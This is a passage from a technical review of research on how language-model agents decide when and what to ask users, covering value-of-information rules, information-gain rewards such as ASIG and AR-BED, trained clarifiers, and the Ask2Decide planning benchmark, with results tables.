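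The penalty for repetition explains only part of the reduction in questions. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced them by 18–27% and changed the other measures by less than 3%. The rule also needs few calls to the language model for a method of this kind, because its scoring is arithmetic. It made about 18 calls per task, compared with 40 for the even-split method and 14 to 16 for the simpler ones.

### The same probabilities in a reward

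Suri and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on When2Call, a dataset in which a model must choose between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. The ordinary reward was up to 2 points for the right type of action, plus smaller amounts for the right format and tool call. The modified version multiplied the points for the type of action by a certainty weight, which is the product of the parameter probabilities for a tool call and 1 minus that product for a question.

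In the flight example, the product is 1/6, so a correct decision to ask earns 2 × 5/6 = 1.67 points. If only the card were missing, the same decision would earn 1 point. If the model marked nothing as missing, a question would earn nothing, even if asking was correct. The reward therefore trains the model to identify what is missing as well as to ask.

The reward uses neither EVPI nor the penalty for repetition. It also treats a value the user gave the same as one the model made up, since both have probability 1. The model has to learn the difference from the labels that mark when a call was right.

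The table shows accuracy on When2Call in percent when the models wrote their answers freely.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | Reward weighted by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 62.9 |

Ordinary training produced nearly two thirds of the smaller model's improvement, and the certainty weight added 10 points. For the larger model, the weight added 18 points. These figures are from the best of three runs for each setting. The gains were much smaller in other formats. When the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each option, models trained with the weighted reward scored 2 or 3 points lower than those trained with the ordinary one. Part of what the models learned may therefore have been how to express a decision in the training format.

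### Rewarding a separate model for clarifying the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, leave the agent unchanged and train a small second model, the clarifier, to ask questions for it. They use τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the customer a question or indicates that none is needed.

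In training, a question earns the amount by which the exchange raises the probability of the customer's true goal G*, a written description the clarifier never sees during the conversation:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\big[\ln P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \ln P(G^* \mid x)\big].$$

Here x is the conversation so far, Q and A are the question and answer, and L is the length of the goal in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Staying silent gets a reward of zero. An irrelevant exchange can make the goal harder to predict and get a negative reward, so the clarifier can learn when not to ask. However, the reward doesn't account for the customer's time, so any question that helps at all scores higher than silence.

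CIGAsk's reward is similar but measures the probability of the correct answer, and it worked much worse when the model being trained was also the judge. Deng and colleagues let the clarifier judge itself, so that the reward reflects its own uncertainty, but their simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise the clarifier would be rewarded for vague questions too.

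With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the success rate from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%. Rewarding questions that another language model judged good gave a success rate of only 13.2%. Even when Deng and colleagues told the agent the full goal at the start, it succeeded only 18.0% of the time, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

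They then paired the same clarifier with five agent models. They report that success rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.3%. But the five results in their table average 27.0%, so the gain should be 3.4 points. That average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points. The gain is small, but every agent improved in both settings. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because the agents needed fewer steps of their own.

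### Comparing the rule and the reward

Suri and colleagues tested the rule on ClarifyBench and the reward on When2Call, so their results don't show which use of the probabilities is better. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tried the rule on When2Call with Qwen3-4B. The rule raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.4% without any training, slightly more than ordinary reinforcement learning (72.5%). Their method, TRUST, reached 80.8%. Like Suri and colleagues' reward, TRUST's reward is weighted by certainty, but TRUST measures certainty by how predictable the response is to the model that wrote it, not by counting permitted values.

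Zhou and colleagues also found that ordinary training made the model confident in many of its mistakes. Before training, the model was usually less certain about its wrong decisions than about its right ones. Ordinary training raised the overlap in certainty between the two groups from about 35% to 70%, while TRUST kept it at 35%. On ToolSandbox, a test with longer tasks, ordinary training reduced the score from 52.9 to 39.4, while the rule left it almost unchanged at 52.5. A rule outside the model can't damage the model's other abilities in this way.

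Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, ran both SAGE-Agent and the clarifier from Deng and colleagues on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks.

| Method | Success | Questions to the user | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% | – | 28.9 |
| SAGE-Agent | 21.1% | 1.9 | 34.5 |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | 22.9% | 2.7 | 23.6 |

The difference in success is about four retail tasks, so it could be due to chance. The trained clarifier finished in far fewer steps, although it asked more questions. It had been trained on other tasks from the same simulated shop, while SAGE-Agent had no training. On τ³-Bench, a newer version of the benchmark, SAGE-Agent succeeded on 24.0% of tasks and the clarifier, with no further training, on 24.3%.

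Huang and colleagues got a less favourable result for the reward when testing CLEAT. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward like the one Deng and colleagues use. On another version of τ-Bench, the trained model succeeded on 18.0% of retail tasks, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model and 27.5% for a VoI rule adapted from Dong and colleagues. The rule also led on airline tasks, 31.7% to 25.0%, but was a percentage point behind on telecoms.

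Because SAGE-Agent uses an explicit rule, a developer can see which parameters are blank and change λ without retraining a model.

### When the request does not fit the parameters

A list of permitted values lets the agent spot some infeasible requests before it acts. If a user wants to delete page 30 of a 20-page document, the number is outside the permitted range, so the agent can ask about it. On the infeasible requests in ClarifyBench, SAGE-Agent had slightly higher coverage than the even-split method, with about half as many questions. If a call fails anyway, the agent tries to repair it or asks the user about the error.

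Wishes that match no parameter are harder to account for. Suppose the traveller has to be in London by three o'clock, but the booking function has no parameter for arrival time. Once the class and card are settled, one call has probability 1 and the agent books it, even if the flight lands at five. The probability describes how completely the agent has settled the function's parameters, not whether the user will be happy with the booking.

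Deng and colleagues' reward can cover such a wish, because the written goal may mention the deadline. But it counts every token of the goal equally, so it has the same weakness as expected information gain (EIG). In an example from Huang and colleagues, asking which airline the user prefers reveals part of the goal but doesn't help the assistant choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times.

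The missing information may also be something the user shouldn't have to supply. Li, Zhang and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-Bench and found that 89.1% concerned facts about the outside world, such as the state of an order or the airline's rules, and 10.9% concerned the user's wishes. In one example, an assistant asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Getting the missing number can have a high VoI, but a rule that scores only questions to the user leaves out the option of looking it up.

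The PROUR method has a language model propose several readings of the user's goal and estimate the likely next action under each one. If the readings lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the next action is uncertain even under a single reading, it checks the available records and rules. It succeeded on 28.2% of the τ-Bench tasks in 21.3 steps, with 2.2 questions to the user and 4.8 checks.

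## Training the calculation into the model: ASIG, AR-BED and a Bayesian teacher

Explicit rules such as SAGE-Agent and PROUR repeat their calculations at every step of every conversation. This is fast when ordinary code does the scoring, as in Battleship, but slow when a language model has to supply each probability. Kriz and colleagues measured 2,376 seconds (about 40 minutes) for one game of 20 Questions with BED-LLM, or about two minutes per question over 20 questions.

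Amortisation moves this work into training. Two methods from 2026, ASIG and AR-BED, reward a model for the expected information gain (EIG) of its questions. A third trains a model to imitate a small program that calculates EIG.

### Scoring a whole sequence at once

The idea predates its use with language models. Deep adaptive design, which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to read the results so far and output the next experiment. Training the network to copy the standard procedure, in which a program updates its belief and calculates EIG before each experiment, would require running that slow procedure many times to produce examples.

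Deep adaptive design avoids this because the EIGs of the separate steps add up to the EIG of the whole sequence. As Kriz and colleagues explain, a trainer can therefore wait until the end and score a finished sequence of questions and answers, h, in one calculation:

$$\text{score}(h) = \log_2 \frac{p(h \mid \theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h \mid \theta_\ell)}.$$

Here θ₀ is the true hypothesis, θ₁ to θ_L are others drawn at random from the prior, and p(h | θ) is the probability of all the answers if θ is true. Suppose the hidden animal is a koala and the trainer draws 15 others. If only the koala and one other animal fit every answer after three questions, the score is log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. Calculating it doesn't require updating beliefs between questions. The score can't exceed log₂(L + 1), which is 4 bits here, so a short list of alternatives understates how much a long series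 of good questions reveals.

These networks chose from a fixed range of settings, such as a point on a plane. A language model can write any question, so a trainer can't work out the likely answers to all of them in advance. ASIG and AR-BED instead estimate those answers during training, and they differ mainly in what they use to do so.

### ASIG: rewarding the question and the guess

Hartmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to play 20 Questions. Their method, ASIG (amortised sequential information gathering), starts from a partly played game, has the model continue it eight times for three questions each, and reinforces the continuations with above-average rewards. The reward is

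$$R = \mathrm{EIG}(q_1) + \frac{o_1 + 0.9\,o_2 + 0.81\,o_3}{2.71},$$

where q₁ is the first new question and o is 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. To calculate the EIG, the model in training goes through BED-LLM's steps for listing possible targets and predicting their answers.

By this formula, a correct guess earns 1.8 for the outcome if made at once and 0.8 if made two questions later, while three questions without a correct guess earn −1. An informative first question can add as much as 1. The deduction for each unsuccessful question pushes the model to name a target as soon as it reasonably can. The untrained models rarely made specific guesses, so Hartmann and colleagues left the EIG out of the reward for the first half of training.

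The training games covered 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as cities, musical instruments and rivers. The test used animals and plants, which were not among the training categories. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five rounds of 100 games.

| Model and category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
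| 14B, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate in both categories. The larger model gained 4.2 and 1.8 points, not much more than the variation between rounds. ASIG takes no more computing to run than the untrained model, so it played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM, but BED-LLM still did better on plants.

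In one game the target was a fir. The untrained 7B model asked whether the plant smelled sweet and had glossy leaves, asked about conifers only at question 15, and ran out of questions. The trained model asked about conifers at question 9, tried pine, cedar and spruce, and named the fir at question 16. Across all games, training made the 7B model guess specific answers earlier but hardly changed the 14B model's guessing. Learning to guess may therefore account for much of the improvement. Hartmann and colleagues did not compare EIG alone with the outcome reward alone, so how much EIG contributed is unclear.

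The training left the models' other abilities intact. Scores on three general tests of language models moved by 0.2 points at most.

### Why BED-LLM did so much worse here

On animals, the reimplemented BED-LLM was 8.6 points worse than the untrained 14B model, whereas in the original experiments it beat plain prompting every time. Choudhury and colleagues reported a rise on the same 100 animals from 8% to 63% with Llama-3.1-8B, which started out about as weak as Qwen's 7B model, and from 45% to 95% with Qwen2.5-72B. Small model size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

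One change was in the scoring. Choudhury and colleagues had the model pick its best guess from its list after every answer, without using up a question. A game counted as a success if the guess after the twentieth answer was right. Hartmann and colleagues counted a game as a success only if one of the 20 questions named the target, so the model had to use questions to guess.

The reimplementation also used a 72B model to answer and a 7B or 14B model to predict the answers, whereas in the original main tests one model did both. If the large model answers that the animal is a predator, and the small one gives that answer a very low probability for the right animal, the filter permanently removes the right animal. In the original paper, BED-LLM still did better than plain prompting when the two models differed, but the mismatch probably harms the filter more when the predicting model is weak.

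The reimplementation also forced a guess whenever fewer than three candidates remained, whereas the original waited until there was only one. A weak model may have few candidates left only because it can't think of others, and each wrong guess uses up a question.

Hartmann and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. Kriz and colleagues had similar trouble with BED-LLM on Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, where it did worse in some categories than the untrained model without reasoning. The cause was probably a bad list of hypotheses, as it was in the original tests without the filter.

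### AR-BED: probabilities from outside the model

ASIG has this weakness too, since the model being trained supplies the hypotheses and predicted answers used to calculate its own reward. AR-BED (amortized reasoning for Bayesian experimental design), the method of Kriz and colleagues, gets both from outside that model. In the animal training task, the hypotheses are a fixed list of 200 animals with equal starting weights. GPT-5, a much stronger model, estimates how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" are for each animal and question. A program then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and calculates the EIG. Once trained, the model needs neither the list nor GPT-5.

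An outside source gives a weak model better estimates than its own. It also keeps the standard for a good question fixed. If the model's own weights φ determine the reward R for a game h, the direction that would increase the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R_\phi(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\phi(h)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)\big].$$

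The first part makes high-scoring questions more likely, and the second changes the scores. Suppose training shifts the model's predictions until it expects about half of its listed animals to be nocturnal. "Is it nocturnal?" would then score one bit, even if nearly all the animals are active by day. Training such as ASIG's treats each reward as a fixed number and so follows only the first part, but the model's predictions still change as its weights change. If the predictions come from an outside source, the second part is zero.

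Kriz and colleagues also train the model to reason in writing before each question, and reinforce the reasoning together with the question that follows. Before training, Gemma-4-E4B did worse with reasoning than without it. Training it to ask without reasoning raised its success rate on animals but lowered it on plants. The version trained to reason had the highest success rate of these versions in all four categories tested, including 43% on animals, 41% on plants and 17% on celebrities. The test animals were not targets in training, but they were on the list of 200, so the result on plants is better evidence that the model learned something general.

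AR-BED did better than ASIG on animals, plants and countries, and the two did about equally well on celebrities. The ASIG version in this comparison left out the reward for guessing correctly, which may have been an important part of the original method. The comparison therefore tests the two ways of calculating EIG more than the two complete methods.

Averaging over possible answers also helped on animals, but not on celebrities. Kriz and colleagues trained another version on the information gained from the answer the target actually gave, much as CIGAsk does. On animals, its success rate was 34%, compared with 43% for the version trained on EIG, whose averaged reward doesn't depend on whether one particular answer was lucky. On celebrities, the version trained on actual answers did better, 23% to 17%.

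### What the computing costs

A game took 39 seconds with AR-BED and 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM, about 61 times as long. AR-BED also trained faster than ASIG, taking 47 seconds per step instead of 136, partly because the program can store GPT-5's predictions and reuse them when the same question comes up again.

At that speed, AR-BED's 250 training steps take about 3.3 hours, as long as BED-LLM needs for five games. If the timings are comparable, the time saved in play almost immediately makes up for the time spent on training. This leaves out the price of GPT-5's predictions and the work of preparing the list and the 1,200 partly played training games. A new task may also require retraining, which would reduce the saving.

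### When the list is wrong

Training on a narrow list harms the model's later performance. Kriz and colleagues trained one version on 100 varied animals and another on 100 mammals, then asked both to identify animals of all kinds. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent first question, but its EIG is zero if every animal on the list is a mammal, so training never rewarded it. The version trained on mammals identified 17% of the animals, compared with 41% for the other. It did worse than the untrained model on animals other than mammals, and worse than the version trained on the varied list even on mammals.

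An explicit rule with the wrong list would make the same mistake, but a person reading the list could notice that it contained no birds. With a trained model, a person could notice the gap only from the questions it asks. An assistant would have a similar gap if its list of intents came from last year's customers and none of them travelled with a wheelchair.

### Rewarding questions that pay off later

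Training can look more than one question ahead at no extra cost in use. Kriz and colleagues let the model continue the game for K questions and reward the first question for the information that all of them bring:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{EIG}(q_{t+k}),$$

where γ, which they set to 0.5 for 20 Questions, gives less weight to later questions.

The experiment used an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Twenty-four of the tests form three groups of eight, and only one group is informative about the current patient. The remaining test identifies that group but gives no information about the disease, so its one-step expected information gain (EIG) is zero. A rule that looks one step ahead therefore prefers any test with a small chance of being informative.

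Kriz and colleagues trained two copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one with K = 1 and the other with K = 2. A separate program made the diagnosis from the test results, so the evaluation measured only the models' choice of tests.

| Success rate after | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 tests | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 tests | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model with K = 2 learned to begin with the test that reveals the group. After that test it can only guess among 32 diseases, but after the fifth it is far ahead. Each result comes from a single training run, though a gap of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

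In ordinary 20 Questions, looking ahead helped much less. Over three questions, the model with K = 2 gained about 0.017 bits more per question than the model with K = 1, whose typical question yields about half a bit. K = 3 gave a smaller gain than K = 2. A simulation with GPT-5 suggests why the benefit is limited. Choosing the first question for its value over three questions left 18 possible animals after the third, compared with about 20 when it was chosen for its immediate EIG. The two methods often chose different questions early in the game and agreed more often later.

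*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) applies lookahead to open-ended conversations. It gives each question one reward for the pieces of information it draws out, up to a cap, and another for how well several simulated continuations of the conversation turn out. Each continuation is scored by how completely the answer covers what the user needed, minus a penalty for every turn, so a question's score includes the penalties for the questions it leads to.

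### Imitating a Bayesian program

Another way to train the calculation into a model is to show it what a good questioner would do, rather than reward it for how good its own questions are. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, wrote a small program that keeps a belief, asks the question with the highest EIG and updates the belief after each answer. They ran the program on thousands of generated puzzles and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the transcripts.

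In the first of three puzzles, three hidden electronic circuits each turn three input bits into one output bit. The player may test 18 of the 24 combinations of circuit and input and must then state all 24 outputs. In the second, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes of films. The player asks ten questions, each about which of two films the user prefers, and then recommends one of 40 others. The third is a word game like Wordle with 40 possible words.

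One set of transcripts contained only the program's questions and final decisions. The other also included the program's belief before each move. For films, this belief was written as an estimate of the eight weights and, at the end, a score for each of the 40 films.

| Puzzle | Untrained | Trained on actions only | Trained on beliefs too | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits: all 24 outputs right | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
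| Films: best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Words: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

By a slightly more lenient measure, the trained 8B model scored 97.4% on circuits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in the benchmark's original report, scored 39.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, so current models may do much better.

Writing out the belief made almost no difference on circuits, where the final answer mostly repeats answers already received. On films, the player has to work out eight weights from ten comparisons and then score 40 films. The model trained only on actions asked reasonable questions but struggled to choose the right film from the answers. When Li, Chang and Garcia gave it the program's questions and answers, its success rate stayed at 8.5%. When an accurate Bayesian calculation chose the film from the model's own questions and answers,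 the rate rose to 30.5%. Llama-4-Scout had the same problem in Battleship, where better questions helped little until a program chose the shots.

The written beliefs also made the trained model easier to check. On films, its recommendation matched the highest score it had written in 98% of games. When it gave a wrong output on circuits, the error was usually already visible in the belief it wrote before answering. But the model could not recover from its mistakes. In about 2% of word games it failed to find the word, usually because it had dropped the right word from its written list and then repeated one guess until the attempts ran out. The program never drops the right word, so its transcripts contain no examples of correcting that mistake.

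The program's choice of questions mattered most. Without written beliefs, a model trained on transcripts with random questions solved 50% of the circuit puzzles, while one trained on questions chosen by EIG solved 92%. A model trained on transcripts from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model nearly nine times its size, solved none. An exact Bayesian program was a worse teacher on circuits than the approximate one, and the model trained on its transcripts solved 64%. Li, Chang and Garcia suspect that the exact program broke ties between equally good questions less predictably, which made it harder to imitate. They trained each version only once.

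Training the calculation into the model saved no computing here. The program took about 3 seconds per film puzzle on an ordinary processor. The trained model took 120 seconds on a data-centre graphics chip when it wrote out its beliefs, and it made worse recommendations. If someone can write such a program for a task, the assistant should call it as a tool. Training would be worthwhile only if the model could apply what it learned to tasks for which nobody can write the program.

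### Whether the skill carries over

Li, Chang and Garcia tested this by training models on two of the puzzles and testing them on the third. The models solved no circuit puzzles, needed 30 attempts on the word game, and recommended the best film 2.8% of the time, all about the same as the untrained model. Their questions about circuits drew out enough information to determine the answer in only 4.7% of games, compared with 45.7% for the untrained model. Li, Chang and Garcia also trained models on two puzzles to rank eight possible questions by EIG. On the third puzzle, these models ranked questions no better than the untrained model, so the training had taught a separate procedure for each puzzle.

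The two methods that reward EIG have had more reported success, both on MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before someone answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Hartmann and colleagues used it to test the models they had trained on ordinary 20 Questions. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the 14B model. MediQ has about 1,400 cases, so these differences could easily be chance. The share of cases in which the 7B model gave a wrong answer too early fell from 36.1% to 33.4%, but the 14B model did this slightly more often than before.

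Kriz and colleagues report larger gains, but for a model trained on something closer to the test. They trained a new model on a medical form of 20 Questions instead of using the version trained on animals, and took its 150 target diseases from MediQ's own answer options. This model asked the patient five questions, and GPT-5 then made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases that were not on the training list, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties the training had not covered. With 95 and 92 cases, the gains are four and five extra correct diagnoses. GPT-5 also assigned a higher probability to the right answer in both groups, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

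These results are compatible. A language model already knows a great deal about both diseases and animals, and can ask about either in plain English. Good questions about skin diseases and nerve diseases are much more alike than a circuit test and a choice between two films. An assistant trained on 20 Questions might ask somewhat better questions about a patient, but there is little reason to expect it to know what to ask about a flight booking.

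### Good probabilities without the calculation

Training could also improve only the model's probabilities and leave the choice of question to the model. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tried this with biology experiments instead of questions to a user. Each case gives the model a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell, and results from related published experiments. The model must state the probability that the hypothesis is true.

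Half the hypotheses were true, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored no better than someone who always said 50%. The two models could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B with a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not. The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If a hypothesis is 80% likely, saying 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.84, and saying 1 gives 0.80. The trained model, Ibis0, was much better calibrated.

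Qwen3 also updated its beliefs more accurately after training. When it answered without reasoning, its updates after each result had been about eight times larger than they should have been, and training brought them close to the right size. This matters for choosing questions because EIG and value of information (VoI) both depend on how much an answer would change the model's beliefs.

In the second part of the study, the model chose which of 16 hidden experimental results to reveal first. The table gives the average fall in uncertainty about the hypothesis.

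| How the experiment was chosen | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| By the best model asked to pick one | 0.062 |
| By EIG, with outcomes drawn from the training data | 0.131 |
| By EIG, with outcomes from a trained simulator | 0.155 |

When asked to pick an experiment, Ibis0 did no better than the other models, even though its probabilities were better calibrated. The calibration helped only when a program used those probabilities to calculate each experiment's EIG. In BED-LLM, GPT-4o similarly chose much worse questions when it had to judge for itself which one was most informative.

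The advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. A version of Ibis0 measured the information gained, which favours a method that chooses experiments by Ibis0's beliefs. The EIG method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 choosing directly on a second measure, the probability given to the truth as more results came in. Igoe and colleagues never rewarded Ibis0 for choosing good experiments, and their result shows that a model doesn't acquire this skill from learning to state accurate probabilities. AR-BED suggests that training can teach it directly.

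Igoe and colleagues trained a version of the model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its probabilities were still about right on average, but it was much worse at telling which hypotheses were true. Its calibration may have carried over because half of the hypotheses were true in every area.

The EIG calculation needs five model calls for each experiment. Two simulate results, one that supports the experiment's hypothesis and one that does not. Another estimates how likely the supporting result is, and the last two estimate how each result would change the belief. For 16 experiments, that is 80 calls. This is little computation before a laboratory experiment that takes days, but a lot before asking a user a simple question, such as whether they want an aisle seat.

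## Ask2Decide: whether agents ask for the facts that change the decision

A model can learn to ask informative questions and still ask about things that make no difference to the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing delivery vans, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. The agent, a language model that can call an optimisation solver, starts with a short request and the organisation's records. A person or a second language model plays the operator, who knows several facts that the records lack or get wrong, such as that a truck broke down this morning or a nurse's certificate has lapsed.

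The operator can send at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object. It gives a useful reply to "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not to "Any other constraints?" Without this rule, one question could reveal every fact. The rule also makes the tasks harder than real ones, because a real dispatcher would probably answer "Is there anything else I should know?"

The agent then submits a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it. The main score comes from the first plan, because after a rejection the agent knows something is wrong, even if it asked badly.

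### What not knowing a fact can cost

A program compares each plan with the best possible plan under the true facts. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for an infeasible plan. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

To value a single fact h, Tang and colleagues compare two versions of the problem, θ₀ without the fact and θ₁ with it. An agent that doesn't know which version is real still has to commit to one plan x. The regret of the fact is the loss ℓ of the safest plan, meaning the plan whose worse case is least bad:

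$$\Delta_h = \min_{x}\,\max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_1)\}.$$

Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but the driver may have to be back by 10:00, and the shortest route that allows this is 120 km. If the driver has to be back by then, the 100 km route has a loss of 1 and the 120 km route has a loss of 0. If not, the 120 km route has a loss of 0.2. No other route has a lower worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.2.

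This calculation needs no probabilities, unlike the value of information (VoI). If the driver has to be back early with probability p, the short route has an expected loss of p and the long one 0.2(1 − p). Asking removes the loss, so the VoI is the smaller of these two expected losses. It is 0.01 when p is 0.01, about 0.17 when p is 1/6, and 0.1 when p is 0.5, while the regret is 0.2 in every case.

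The VoI of a fact cannot exceed its regret, because the agent can choose the safest plan without asking, and that plan's average loss is no more than its worst loss. If the regret is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so the VoI is also zero at any probability. Regret therefore suits a benchmark, where the designers make up the facts and any probability they assigned would be arbitrary.

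However, it is a poor guide to whether to ask, because it gives the same value to a likely early return as to one that happens once in ten years. *Expected* regret avoids this by weighting each possible loss by its probability. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses it to model how people choose between acting and asking. Participants asked more clarifying questions when they were uncertain or when errors had worse consequences. The model accounted for the interaction between these two factors better than versions that left one out.

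Missing a fact causes no regret if knowing it would leave the best decision unchanged, even when the fact is bad news. In a task about blending sweets, the records give out-of-date prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so not knowing that price has zero regret. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and not knowing it has a regret of 0.093.

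### Facts that matter only in combination

In another task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Tang and colleagues calculate the regret of each hidden fact twice, once for an agent that has only the records and once for an agent that knows every other hidden fact.

| Hidden fact | Regret, knowing only the records | Regret, knowing all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
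| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues call the fact about vehicle 2 a twin. It has the same form as the fact about vehicle 1 and sounds just as important, but it doesn't change the best plan. If the two return times are equally uncertain, asking about either has the same expected information gain (EIG).

The ride limit is a problem for rules that use one-step lookahead. A rule that treats the records as correct on everything else gives the question about the limit a VoI of exactly zero, however likely the limit is, so it would ask about vehicle 1 instead. As the other facts came in, the VoI of asking about the limit would rise, and a rule that recalculates after each answer could then ask about it. One-step lookahead fails completely only when no single fact is worth asking about at the start, as with the two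 indirect questions about Sam.

The return time of vehicle 1 has the opposite problem. It looks very valuable at the start, but an agent that knew everything else would lose almost nothing by not knowing it. Asking about it first makes sense if the operator is likely to answer only one question, but is nearly useless if the operator will answer them all. A rule therefore needs some estimate of how many more questions the user will accept. A policy could learn this in training if the reward counts later questions, as Kriz and colleagues' reward does.

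An agent with a solver could work out part of this itself by changing vehicle 1's return time in its model, solving the problem again and checking whether the plan changes. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way and call an agent guided by regret a natural baseline. They did not test one, and none of the systems they evaluated used an explicit VoI rule. Such an agent would also have to think of a ride limit before it could test one, because the records don't mention it.

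### What four models asked about

Tang and colleagues tested four models, three of them from "Flash" lines, which developers design for speed and low cost. A simulated operator answered their questions. The table gives averages over the 43 tasks. Its last two columns count the facts the operator disclosed before the first plan.

| Model | Questions | First plans infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss if given every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
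|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did badly on large problems even with all the facts.

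The three models that asked regularly learned the relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the twins. Each share is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so any one model's difference could be due to chance. On the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

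Feedback hides much of this. After up to two revisions, the average losses of GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek were between 0.42 and 0.45, although their first plans had differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything and still cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Benchmarks that score only the final result can therefore make poor questioners look nearly as good as better ones.

### How people answered the same agent

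Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. The participants could see the hidden facts and a check of whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A default simulated operator, a language model with the same facts and rules for answering, did this in 7% of replies.

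The agent's first plan was infeasible in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of sessions with the default operator. Its final plan was infeasible in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the default operator. The default operator was therefore harder to question but gave more help after a mistake.

The researchers then built CalOp, a simulated operator whose reactions follow the rates they had measured in people. It withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. The average loss of the final plan was 0.100 with CalOp, 0.117 with people and 0.085 with the default operator, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In this experiment, how freely the operator explained mistakes had little effect on the quality of the agent's final plan. Real dispatchers might explain more than the participants did, because they need the plan to work.

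### Other comparisons of simulated and real users

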